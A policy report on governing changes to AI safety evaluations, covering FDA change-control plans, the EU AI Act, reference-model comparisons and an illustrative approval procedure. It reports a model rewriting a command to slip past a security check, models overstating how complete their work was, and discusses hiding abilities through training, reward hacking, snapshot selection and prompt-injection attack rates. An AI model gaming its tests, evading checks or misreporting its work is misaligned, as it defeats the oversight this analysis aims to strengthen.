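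The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results it must achieve. The third, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of the changes. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the planned changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and must keep the product within its intended use. The maker also has to say whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every customer will get the same version.

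If the maker fails to meet its own test criteria, or makes a significant change that isn't in the plan, it will probably need a new authorisation first. The FDA warns that departing from a plan can make a product illegal to sell, and that the agency may seize the product or seek a court order. A plan is therefore a conditional approval, which is much stricter than a company's promise to manage its changes responsibly.

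The invented developer could write a similar plan for replacing its AI judge with a newer version. The description would cover a new judge but no change to the tasks or the scoring rule. Under the protocol, the developer would regrade the saved answers of M1, M2 and one open-weight model, along with 400 answers already marked by outside experts. The new judge would have to recognise at least as many of the genuine successes as the reviewed judge, and could not lower any model's score by more than 2 points. The impact assessment would explain how a judge that is too strict could leave a dangerous model without safeguards, and how the protocol guards against that. The stricter grader in the first table would fail by 5 points, so the developer would have to ask for approval in the ordinary way.

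A plan of this kind suits the test better than the model. Akhtyamov argues that a reviewer can read a change to an agent's harness as a set of edits, each with a reason and a test result, but can't break down a change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) this way. His simulated lending system therefore keeps the weights fixed. An AI developer can't do that, because the purpose of a training run is to produce new weights. But the test's task instructions, graders' prompts and harness code are all text, so a reviewer can compare two versions line by line.

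Even then, pass criteria are hard to choose in advance. In the most demanding version of one of Akhtyamov's experiments, the system adopted the right repair in only 5 of 10 runs, because random errors alone pushed the repair over the program's 0.5% limit on newly wrong answers. With a 1% limit, the system adopted it in all 10. A 2-point limit for a new judge could likewise block a good judge by chance, unless the plan specifies enough repeated runs.

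The more serious objection is that nobody can list a future model's abilities in advance. A stroke detector has the same intended use after retraining, so its maker knows what to test. But M2 might have abilities that none of the 200 tasks covers. For example, the tasks might each test a single agent, while M2 can direct hundreds of agents at once, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Every change to the judge could then meet the plan's criteria while the test as a whole missed the main danger.

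A plan can reduce this problem by stating when it expires. The hypothetical developer's plan might lapse if M2 gets a new kind of tool, an incident reveals an ability that the tasks don't cover, or outside testers find a new way to use the model for attacks. These conditions would catch new abilities only after somebody noticed them, so the developer would still need open-ended testing outside the plan.

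### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The Act then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

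These high-risk rules don't yet apply. EU legislators agreed this year to postpone them to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. As of June, the legislators had not formally adopted the postponement. Akhtyamov gives 2 December 2027 as the date for credit scoring.

CERRE uses a hiring system to show how hard it is to decide whether a change is substantial. If a company adds video analysis and also starts using the system for internal promotions, the change is probably substantial. If it retrains the system every year on the latest applications, the answer is less clear, because the system's accuracy may shift between demographic groups even though the data are of the same kind. The answer is also unclear if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the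 system. It depends largely on what the first assessment said, because a broader assessment allows more of the later changes to count as foreseen. Providers therefore have to decide how broadly to write it.

An AI developer would have the same incentive. A plan that allows "improvements to grading and elicitation" would cover nearly any change the developer might want to make to its tests. The FDA's insistence on specific and verifiable changes is a better standard than "foreseen".

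In another of CERRE's examples, a change that is harmless on its own may affect other systems. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, one of which estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its vendor retrains it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But two of the other systems use its risk scores as inputs. Their makers tested them on the old scores, so the two systems may now work less well even though nobody has changed them.

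Evaluation pipelines have connected parts too. The invented developer might adopt a harness that lets M2 work for longer and so produces much longer records. An AI judge tested only on short records may then miss successes near the end of the longer ones. A plan should therefore require testing the whole pipeline after each change, as well as the new part.

The Act's exemption doesn't apply directly to M1 or M2, because general-purpose models have their own rules. CERRE also points out that general-purpose systems usually lack a first conformity assessment that defines their purpose. Without one, there is no baseline for deciding whether a change is substantial.

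### Comparing a new model with a safe one

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, by Samwald and colleagues, provides such a baseline in its second appendix. A company can treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The company must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. It must also either have completed a full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office its report, or be using a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025.

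A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that doesn't materially add to the risk. The company must know of no other difference, for example in the model's design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. It must also leave a safety margin for measurement error.

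A company that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly report updates. These exemptions make sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the company has already assessed thoroughly.

M2 doesn't qualify, because it scores 9 points more than M1 under either grader. But if M2 had scored 53% under the old grader and 46% under the new one, comparing the 46% with M1's published 46% would make the two models look equal. The appendix refers to scores on the same benchmarks, but it doesn't explicitly require the same grader, harness and token budget. The Code's general requirement for rigorous evaluation should rule out such a comparison, though an explicit sentence would be safer. The European Commission says the Code's signatories have a task force, chaired by the AI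 Office, to help them apply it consistently. That task force would be a natural place to settle this.

The comparison is also weak if the benchmark is saturated, because a far more capable model can then get the same score as the reference. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this, but only if the company replaces its benchmarks in time. The first and third tests could in principle catch a new ability that the benchmarks miss, but they depend on what the company foresees and knows, so they work poorly for abilities that nobody expected.

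A reference model can also lose its status. In an earlier example, the larger token budget raised M1's score to 53%, so the company could no longer justify treating M1 as safe without extra safeguards. For any model it had assessed by comparison with M1, the company would then need to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. It would have six months to do this, which seems long when developers release new models every few months. The Code doesn't explicitly require extra safeguards on the models that relied on M1 in the meantime.

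The Code seems to prevent long chains of comparisons, in which a company compares M2 with M1, M3 with M2 and M4 with M3, and disregards a minor increase each time. A newer model can serve as a reference only after its own full assessment, so one that skipped parts of the process shouldn't qualify. The rule is less strict for models released before July 2025, which can serve as references without having gone through the Code's full assessment.

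### Making claims about a training recipe

The first three approaches still depend on testing particular models. A developer that updates M1 every month might prefer to show once that its training procedure reliably produces safe models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) examines what such a claim would need. It defines a model recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance: the starting model, the data, the procedure, the software and the rules for what varies randomly. A checkpoint, or saved model, is one sample from the recipe.

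Choi and colleagues trained nine language models to detect made-up answers, using four amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. For one combination, most runs reached an accuracy of about 97%, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing. The average was still above the required level, so it didn't reveal the failures. The researchers also checked the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, and none of it stated how often training fails.

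One proposal is a "recipe card" that would state the required score, the failure rate someone is willing to accept, the number of training runs, how many of them failed, and an upper bound on the true failure rate. For dangerous abilities, a run would count as a failure if it produced a model above the threshold.

A developer needs 59 training runs without a failure before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of runs fail. If 5% of runs did fail, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. After 10 runs without a failure, the developer could claim only that the rate is below about 26%. Repeating a short fine-tuning run 59 times may be practical, but no company will train its largest model 59 times to find out how much the results vary.

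New data also create a new recipe under this definition. This matters because Choi and colleagues found that a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs once they adapted it to a related task. M2 has new data and probably a new procedure, so a claim about M1's recipe wouldn't cover it. The claim usually wouldn't cover a monthly update of M1 either, because the update would usually include new data.

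These experiments used fairly small models and a task unlike hacking or virology, so their failure rates don't carry over. But the distinction between a recipe and a checkpoint matters for notice rules. If an outside body accepts the results for one checkpoint of M1, the developer can't assume they hold for next month's checkpoint, even if the product keeps its name. The developer should test every checkpoint it releases, and use repeated runs mainly to measure how much a routine update can change the result.

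### Drift away from the baseline

A boundary can fail gradually even if the developer respects it at every step. Suppose a rule requires notice of any change of method that moves a score by 5 points or more. With each release after M1, the invented developer makes its model 3 points more capable and its test 3 points stricter, so it publishes a score of 46% for M1 and for each of the next three models. Under M1's original method, the four scores would have been 46%, 49%, 52% and 55%. The third model crosses the threshold under that method, but the rule never requires notice because each change of method moves the score by only 3 points.

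If the developer must instead compare each method with the original, the second change brings the total to 6 points, and notice is due by the third release.

US law uses a fixed baseline of this kind for medical devices. A maker can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a predetermined change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become the baseline only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says the impact assessment should compare each planned change with the unmodified device and discuss the cumulative effect of all the changes.

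A fixed baseline also reduces statistical error. If the developer chains four comparisons, each with fresh runs and the earlier standard error of 2.5 points, the combined standard error is about 5 points (2.5 × √4). Comparing the latest method directly with the first avoids most of that increase.

For AI tests, the baseline has to include models as well as a method, because the same change can affect M1 and M2 differently. The developer should keep working copies of the reviewed tasks, harness and grader, along with M1, its saved answers and perhaps an open-weight model that an outside body also holds. It should also measure the total change from this baseline on the newest model, because that model's safeguards are at stake.

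Every baseline eventually needs replacing, because the old harness stops working and the old tasks become too easy. The developer should run the old and new versions side by side while both still give useful results. But a new baseline resets the running total to zero, so a developer who could change baselines at will could avoid the limit. An outside body should therefore review the new version before the developer adopts it, as the FDA does.

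Changes too small to cross the boundary can still matter to people who rely on the results. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the EU's substantial modification rule as a test of whether a system is still legally the same one. Ferrario and Hatherley consider the rule too coarse for updates within the approved limits, because these can still change how far users such as doctors should trust the output. They propose disclosure once a monitored property moves past a set level, because telling users about every update would overwhelm them. For the invented developer, a change of more than 5 points from the baseline could require approval, and a change of more than 2 points could require notice afterward.

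Some drift happens without any deliberate change. An AI agent that keeps a memory may behave differently after a month of use, although its weights are the same. Research offers little guidance on this. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on testing AI agents and found that only 14 were mainly about whether results remain valid over time, compared with 105 on agents' behaviour. One reviewer selected the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the imbalance is large.

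### When the test becomes part of the training

A careful comparison of two versions of the test would reveal the changes discussed so far. But a developer can also change what a score means without altering any task, prompt or grader, by using the scores to train the model or to choose between models.

Abou Mrad and colleagues explain how this happens with AI judges in medicine. Suppose a judge doesn't check whether a doctor's note includes the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A team that keeps the highest-scoring prompt may end up with one that often leaves the instruction out, so the notes get worse even as the score rises. Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers trained a model for medical consultations with a reward that added up points for separate items of advice. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling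 an ambulance, and to make up the points with additional advice. After the training, it did worse on separate criteria written by doctors.

In another study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge model, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model tested. None of this proves the same would happen with tests for dangerous abilities, but the mechanism doesn't depend on medicine.

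In those tests the developer wants a low score. It could train M2 to fail or refuse tasks like the 200 in its test, and M2 might then fail those tasks but still be able to carry out similar attacks. The experiments with password-locked models showed that training can hide an ability without removing it. Conversely, if M2 has trained on the tasks themselves, it may solve them from memory and look more dangerous than it is.

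Selection can have this effect even without any training on the test. Suppose the developer saves five equally capable snapshots of M2, each of which would average 51% over many runs. It tests each one once and releases the one with the lowest score. If chance moves a single run by about 1.8 points, as the earlier example with 26 reversals implies, the lowest of the five will typically score about 49%. The developer can truthfully report that the released snapshot scored below 50% on an unchanged test, but that snapshot would probably score about 51% on a second run.

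Keeping some tasks secret helps only for a while. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a sealed test stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions, and that replacing some of the cases doesn't by itself solve this. They recommend basing the release decision either on cases that played no part in choosing the candidate or on a protocol, fixed in advance, that limits what the team learns from repeated testing. The FDA similarly expects device makers to keep test data independent of the data they use to train and choose between candidate models.

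The EU Code's protection is narrower. Signatories may not train on the inputs or outputs of test runs that outside evaluators conduct under its monitoring rules, unless the evaluators expressly permit it. For signatories' own tests, the Code has only a general requirement that evaluations be scientifically rigorous. A rule about changes to the evaluation pipeline could fill this gap by treating a new use of a test as a change, even if the test's files stay the same. The invented developer would have to record when it first used the 200 tasks, or close copies of them, to train or select a model, and how many candidates it compared. It would then have to test the chosen model on tasks it had not used in making that choice.

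## Which changes to an AI evaluation would need notice or approval?

An AI developer may make hundreds of changes to its tests in a year, and no outside body could review them all. Rules could pick out the important changes by kind, size or consequence. A developer can evade each of these rules in a different way, so they work better together.

### Named changes, numbers and consequences

A list of named changes is the easiest rule to apply. If the list includes "any new grader", the developer knows before it starts work that a duty applies, and an auditor can check by comparing two files. But the developer can evade the rule by renaming a change, such as by recording a new AI judge as a software update. It can also do something that nobody thought to list, such as using the test to choose between snapshots of a model. A list that relies on version numbers is even weaker. *Silent Revision*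 (Zhu, 2026) collected the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and found nine cases in which a developer had changed a document but kept its version label or web address, two of which involved material changes.

A numerical limit also covers changes that nobody listed. But a developer can stay under it by measuring the effect on whichever model shows the smallest shift, splitting one change into several, or bundling two changes that cancel out. Suppose the developer introduces a harness that raises M2's score by 6 points and, on the same day, a grader that lowers it by 6 points. The published score doesn't move, although the harness alone would have shown that M2 was more capable than previously thought. The developer should have to measure each change separately.

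It's also hard to choose the limit. Reuel and colleagues compared published scores that more than one organisation had reported for the same model and metric. In 51.9% of cases, the scores differed by more than 5%. Few results are reported by more than one organisation, so this figure may not be typical, but it suggests that ordinary differences in set-up would often change scores by more than a small limit allows.

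Under a functional rule, a change would need notice or approval if it could alter a decision about releasing a model or adding safeguards. This is closest to what an outside body wants to know. But the developer has to predict whether a change could have that effect, and a company that weighs many pieces of evidence together can nearly always say that no single test was decisive.

Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research show how a functional rule might miss an important change. Anthropic could easily rule out a dangerous level of ability if a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had roughly reached those thresholds. The company still ruled out a dangerous level of ability, based mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully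 automate an entry-level remote research job at the company. By September, the benchmarks were no longer a significant part of the decision, and Anthropic didn't run them for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic had a good reason, since recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of these benchmarks. But a test with no weight can't alter a decision, so a functional rule applied in September would not have required notice or approval. The important change came earlier, when the survey began to count for more than the benchmarks. A functional rule therefore has to cover changes in how much a result counts, as well as changes to the test.

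The three rules can cover one another's gaps if any one of them can trigger a duty, much as in the EU's rules for bank models. Developers must measure the effects of any change on the list, so they can't avoid a duty by not checking. The functional rule determines how strict the duty is. The numerical limit, counted from a fixed baseline, covers a series of changes that each seemed harmless.

### Published proposals for AI

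Most published proposals concern changes to frameworks or models, not to the tests themselves. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, defines a "substantial modification" to a model as a significant change in how a developer deploys it that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. For frameworks, the bill's only criterion is that the change be "significant". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers often change their systems without giving outside testers early access. It expects that more contexts will eventually need criteria for the size of a change, similar to the EU Code's test for "similarly safe" models.

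Zhu's proposal, the most detailed, treats a change to a commitment in a framework as material if it alters any of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is responsible, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, then checked whether someone reading the developer's own account of each revision would have learned about each change.

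The developers' accounts covered eight revisions with 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, a reader couldn't have identified the specific change and its direction from the account. For 30%, the account didn't mention the general kind of commitment involved. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers couldn't have identified 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

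Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. California already requires companies to justify revising a document, but they can do so without identifying everything they changed. Zhu found no improvement after the requirement took effect in January 2026, though eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude models did much of the initial coding and all the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models also often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly. But the difference between weakened and strengthened commitments appeared in seven of the eight revisions, which is decent evidence that a notice should have to state the direction of a change. A similar list would be useful for evaluation pipelines,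 although it wouldn't settle which changes should wait for approval.

### An illustrative decision procedure

The procedure below is an illustration, not an existing rule or anyone's published proposal. It combines ideas from the nuclear, financial, drug and laboratory rules. It assumes the developer has filed a description of its evaluation method with an outside body. The description must cover at least the model version, tasks, elicitation, harness, computing budget, grader, scoring, threshold, decision rule and any outside evaluators. Without this minimum, the developer could avoid the procedure by filing a vague description.

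1. Does the change affect anything in the filed method? If not, the developer records it and goes ahead.
2. Could it alter a decision about any model that is in use or close to release? If not, the developer gives later notice in a regular list. A test counts as able to alter a decision if the developer has ever cited it as a reason for one.
3. Does it make danger look smaller? If it can only make models look more dangerous, the developer may adopt it at once, but must give later notice and act on the new results. If the direction is unknown, the developer proceeds as if the answer were yes.
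4. Has the developer done a bridging study that includes its newest model? If not, it needs approval.
5. What is the total shift since the baseline? If no decision is reversed and the total is within the limit agreed for that test, prior notice is enough. Otherwise, the developer needs approval.

While waiting for approval, the developer can use the new method alongside the old one, as long as it keeps the safeguards required by whichever result is more worrying. This borrows from the European Central Bank's limit on how far an unreviewed model can reduce a bank's capital.

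For example, suppose an outside body has approved the hypothetical developer's stricter grader and the converted threshold of 43%. M2 scores 48% under this method, which becomes the new baseline, and the agreed limit on the total shift from it is 5 points. The developer then plans three changes that each lower M2's score by 2 points. The first two bring the score to 46% and then 44%, a total shift of 4 points, so each needs only prior notice. The third would need approval because it would bring the score to 42%, below the threshold, and the total shift to 6 points, above the limit. Either reason alone would be enough.

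The table applies the procedure to eleven changes, again with a 5-point limit.

| Change | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Later notice if scores stay the same or rise | Delay would only keep a known error in the test. If a fix lowers scores, the developer compares both versions first, and needs approval if a safeguard depends on the result. |
| New harness | Later notice if every model tested scores at least as high | A better harness shows more of what a model can do. If the developer hasn't run its newest model in both harnesses, it needs approval. |
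| New AI judge | Approval, or prior notice after a successful bridging study | A new judge can be stricter or more lenient, but the developer can easily regrade saved answers. |
| Vendor's silent update to the judge | Notice as soon as the developer finds out | Nobody can give prior notice of an unknown change. The developer regrades saved answers and restores any safeguard it has dropped since the update. |
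| Less computing time | Approval, or prior notice after a successful bridging study | Models usually look weaker with less time, but some tests barely depend on it. |
| Testing the safeguarded instead of the unsafeguarded model | Approval | A refusal could look like a lack of ability. Adding the safeguarded model as a second test needs only later notice. |
| Replacing a human trial with an automated proxy | Approval | The proxy measures what the model does alone, not what people achieve with its help. |
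| Retiring a saturated test | Prior notice if a harder test has already run beside it; otherwise approval | The old result may be the main reason for a safeguard, which should stay in place. |
| Raising a threshold from 50% to 60% | Approval | The 10-point shift exceeds the limit, whatever any model scores. |
| Replacing a leaked task set overnight | Notice the same day, with approval to follow | Waiting would keep a compromised test in use. The new tasks can't justify removing a safeguard until someone outside has reviewed them. |
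| Dropping an outside evaluator | Approval | No score changes, but the developer loses an independent check. If the evaluator withdraws, the developer gives notice at once. |

#### Bugs and leaks

Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic published a list of small errors it had corrected in the system card, including wrong model names on some figures and a wrong setting in the description of one test. None of these corrections seems likely to affect a safeguard, so public notice afterwards was surely enough.

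The September card reported a more serious error. Gray Swan, a security company that tests Anthropic's models, found that the models could reason before answering in runs labelled "without thinking". The default had changed with newer models, and the test software hadn't set the option explicitly. Under the illustrative procedure, the developer would have to list every earlier result the error affected and say whether each one rose or fell.

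The leaked task set is the only exception to the usual order. If M2 saw the leaked tasks in training, it may have solved some from memory, so fresh tasks will probably lower its score. The developer might be right that the lower score is more accurate. But if the developer could replace the tasks and drop a safeguard overnight, it would have a reason to report leaks just before a release.

#### Testing a model with its safeguards on

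Anthropic now requires outside tests to run with the safeguards that block certain requests. When these safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older, less capable model may answer instead. In one Gray Swan test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent would read. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, so the published attack rate for Fable 5.1, 9.26%, mostly reflects how Opus 4.8 behaved.

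This made Fable 5.1 look less safe. In a test of hacking ability, switching to an older model would probably make Fable 5.1 look safer, because the older model would solve fewer tasks.

Independent testers faced a similar problem with Claude Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. When a safeguard blocked a request, testers could count it as a failure or send it to Opus 4.8. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get. Both approaches are reasonable, but a developer that switched from one to the other would be measuring something different.

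After security incidents in test environments that weren't isolated from the internet as intended, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A reviewer might well accept this security reason for the policy, but should then ask who still tests the model without those safeguards for dangerous abilities.

#### Replacing people and dropping evaluators

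Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on Anthropic's set of biology tasks, but it was slightly less helpful to participants in a trial with experts. This example shows why an automated score can't simply replace a human trial. Relying on the automated tasks alone would have made the newer model look more dangerous, but with another model it could mean missing a danger.

Reynolds suggests comparing two studies by what they tested, on whom, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period. An automated biology test and a human trial differ on most of these. A developer that wants to replace the trial with the automated test should run both on several models and explain why the relationship between their results would hold for the next model. Even a close match on past models would be weak evidence if the new model helps people in a different way.

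An outside evaluator is harder to value, because its main contribution may be finding a problem that the developer never looked for. Anthropic acknowledged in September that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught its recent incidents. Zhu found that OpenAI had weakened a commitment to continue giving outside researchers and governments access, leaving only an optional provision on third-party evaluation. OpenAI's list of twelve changes omitted this. A rule based on scores would not cover such a change, so the filed method has to include the evaluators.

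### When a model helps to build or grade its own test

A developer may use the model it is testing to write the test software, fix errors or grade answers. It may also use a closely related model, such as an earlier version or one trained on similar data. Either choice gives a model some control over the result, even if the task files and threshold stay the same.

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate the model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could influence the system meant to measure it, and that staff might accept code they didn't fully understand. It thought the risk was low, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in Opus 4.6. That reasoning is somewhat circular if the finding relied partly on software that the model had helped to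 fix.

Ordinary carelessness is a more likely problem than sabotage. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. An engineer who asks such a model to repair a grader may get a confident report that the repair works when it doesn't. Anthropic's monitoring also found at least one case in which Fable 5.1 rewrote a command so that a malfunctioning security check wouldn't recognise it. Another safeguard blocked the command, and such behaviour was very rare, but a test harness contains many checks that might obstruct a model's task.

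Claude models also grade other Claude models. In September, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to judge whether Mythos 5.1 was thinking about how its work would be graded. To test for favouritism, the company had models grade records of bad behaviour that were attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale when told the records were Claude's, which is too small a difference to matter for most decisions. But the experiment measured only the effect of naming the author, and a judge might share another Claude model's blind spots even when it isn't told which model it is grading.

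Anthropic has also asked Claude to review its safety reports. Claude Mythos 5 compared a draft of the September alignment assessment with internal discussions and judged it accurate, but pointed out several omissions. Anthropic published the review with a reply explaining that it needed outside partners' permission to describe two of the omitted observations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar review of the company's August risk report, which took 24 minutes and began with a warning about the reviewer's conflict of interest. These reviews can find gaps, and publishing them is better than keeping them private. They can't replace an outside reviewer, though, because a related model wrote them and the developer chose what it could see.

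It would be impractical to require approval for every line of test code that an AI model writes. The duty could depend on the model's role instead:

- If the model writes or debugs code, the change has the same duty as it would if a person had made it. The developer also records which model did the work, and someone else checks that the grader still accepts known correct answers and rejects known wrong ones. If the tested model has edited its own grader or the software that records its actions, an unrelated model or a person has to review the edit before the developer uses the results.
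- If the tested model or a relative becomes the judge, the developer needs approval unless an unrelated judge or human experts have regraded enough answers to show that no decision would change.
- If the model decides which results deserve investigation, a person also checks a random sample of the rest, including both successes and failures.

Two judges from the same model family shouldn't count as independent. Reynolds makes the general point that a shared model lineage can make separate pieces of evidence depend on each other. A judge from another company would be more independent, although it may share some training data.

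The relationship can also change without anyone editing the test. Suppose the invented developer's engineers always use the newest model as their coding assistant. Once M2 becomes the default, they will be using it to work on its own evaluation. The filed method should therefore state which models may write or grade the test, so that a change of default counts as a change to the method.

### When the direction is unknown or the results don't compare

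When the direction of a change's effect is unknown, the procedure treats the change as if it made danger look smaller. This is cautious but could delay good tests, and even a bridging study doesn't always resolve the uncertainty. In Gray Swan's attacks on coding agents, for example, the older automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. With a stronger attacker, the rates were 90.93% and 56.87%, reversing the order of the two models.

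The new test was harder on both models and reversed their security ranking. If a developer had to add safeguards whenever a new model was less secure than the last one, Fable 5.1 would have needed them under the old test but not the new one. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Opus 4.8, which further complicates the comparison.

Anthropic published both sets of results and announced that the stronger attacker would become its main coding test. This is a good model for a change with mixed effects. The developer runs both tests for at least one release and acts on the more worrying result for each decision, which gives a reviewer time to work out why the results disagree.

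A developer can sometimes improve a test without changing the basis for its decisions. In one biology test, models predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. Anthropic found that two new measures better distinguished recent models. It reported them but kept the original measures for its formal benchmarks, which made the results consistent with earlier system cards and with how its partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had evaluated the human participants. Under the illustrative procedure, adding the new measures would need only later notice, while using them to set a threshold would need approval.

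Improving a test can also mean that readers can no longer use it to compare new models with some older ones. Gray Swan builds one of its tests from attacks that people devised in public competitions. Models that took part in a competition tend to do worse, because people tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for some older models, which made the comparison between the remaining models fairer and allowed it to include 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios.

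When no fair comparison is possible, experts have to set a new threshold, as they would after replacing a saturated test, and an outside body should approve it. Existing models keep their safeguards in the meantime. A new model has no old result to use, so the developer could apply the safeguards of the most capable model it has already assessed, and add more if the new test reveals an ability they weren't designed for.

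## Who should receive the notices, and what would the system cost?

A body that approves changes to AI tests needs specialists who understand them, access to the evidence, and the legal power to refuse. No existing body has all of these. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but a small technical staff. Britain's AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart, but it can't compel a developer to do anything.

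### The possible recipients

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to an official reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure of 36 in July. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people, but these may be the same team Stan counted, since the figures are so close. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says more than 150 people are probably needed and blames EU pay scales for slow hiring. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping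 controls on tech giants*.

The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A draft regulation from March would spell out how far the office can inspect a model. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) explains that officials could get the same access as the developer's own employees, including to model weights. They could also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the officials were testing. But none of these powers lets the office veto a new test before the developer uses it.

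In the US, the obvious federal recipient is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI). It has no permanent head and gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the government or the companies has to act on its findings. The five leading US developers voluntarily give it early access. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

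The centre's independence is also in doubt. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. If the centre reviewed changes to tests, it might be more lenient with developers in political favour.

The National Security Agency (NSA) could also receive the notices. Under an executive order from June, it sets a classified benchmark for cyber ability and decides which models meet it. The order asks developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government checks the NSA's work. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure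 facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, though adding them would take time.

Private verifiers could provide more staff, but *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the policy group ARI, says no healthy market for them exists yet. It proposes that government examiners do all the work at first. If a market developed, each developer would eventually choose one accredited verifier for each type of risk, and the government would assign another. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, so that verifiers wouldn't depend directly on developers for fees.

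King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more optimistic about the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers. He argues that competition will reward good work because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. But a developer may well want a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI criticised Anthropic's draft bill on these grounds. Under that bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Bullock expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Licensing should reduce that risk, and letting the government choose the verifier should reduce it further.

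| Recipient | Capacity | Access | Power to refuse a new test in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, roughly 35 to 40 of them on AI safety | Can demand documents and access to models | None, but it can later order corrections, fine the developer or restrict the model |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Voluntary | None |
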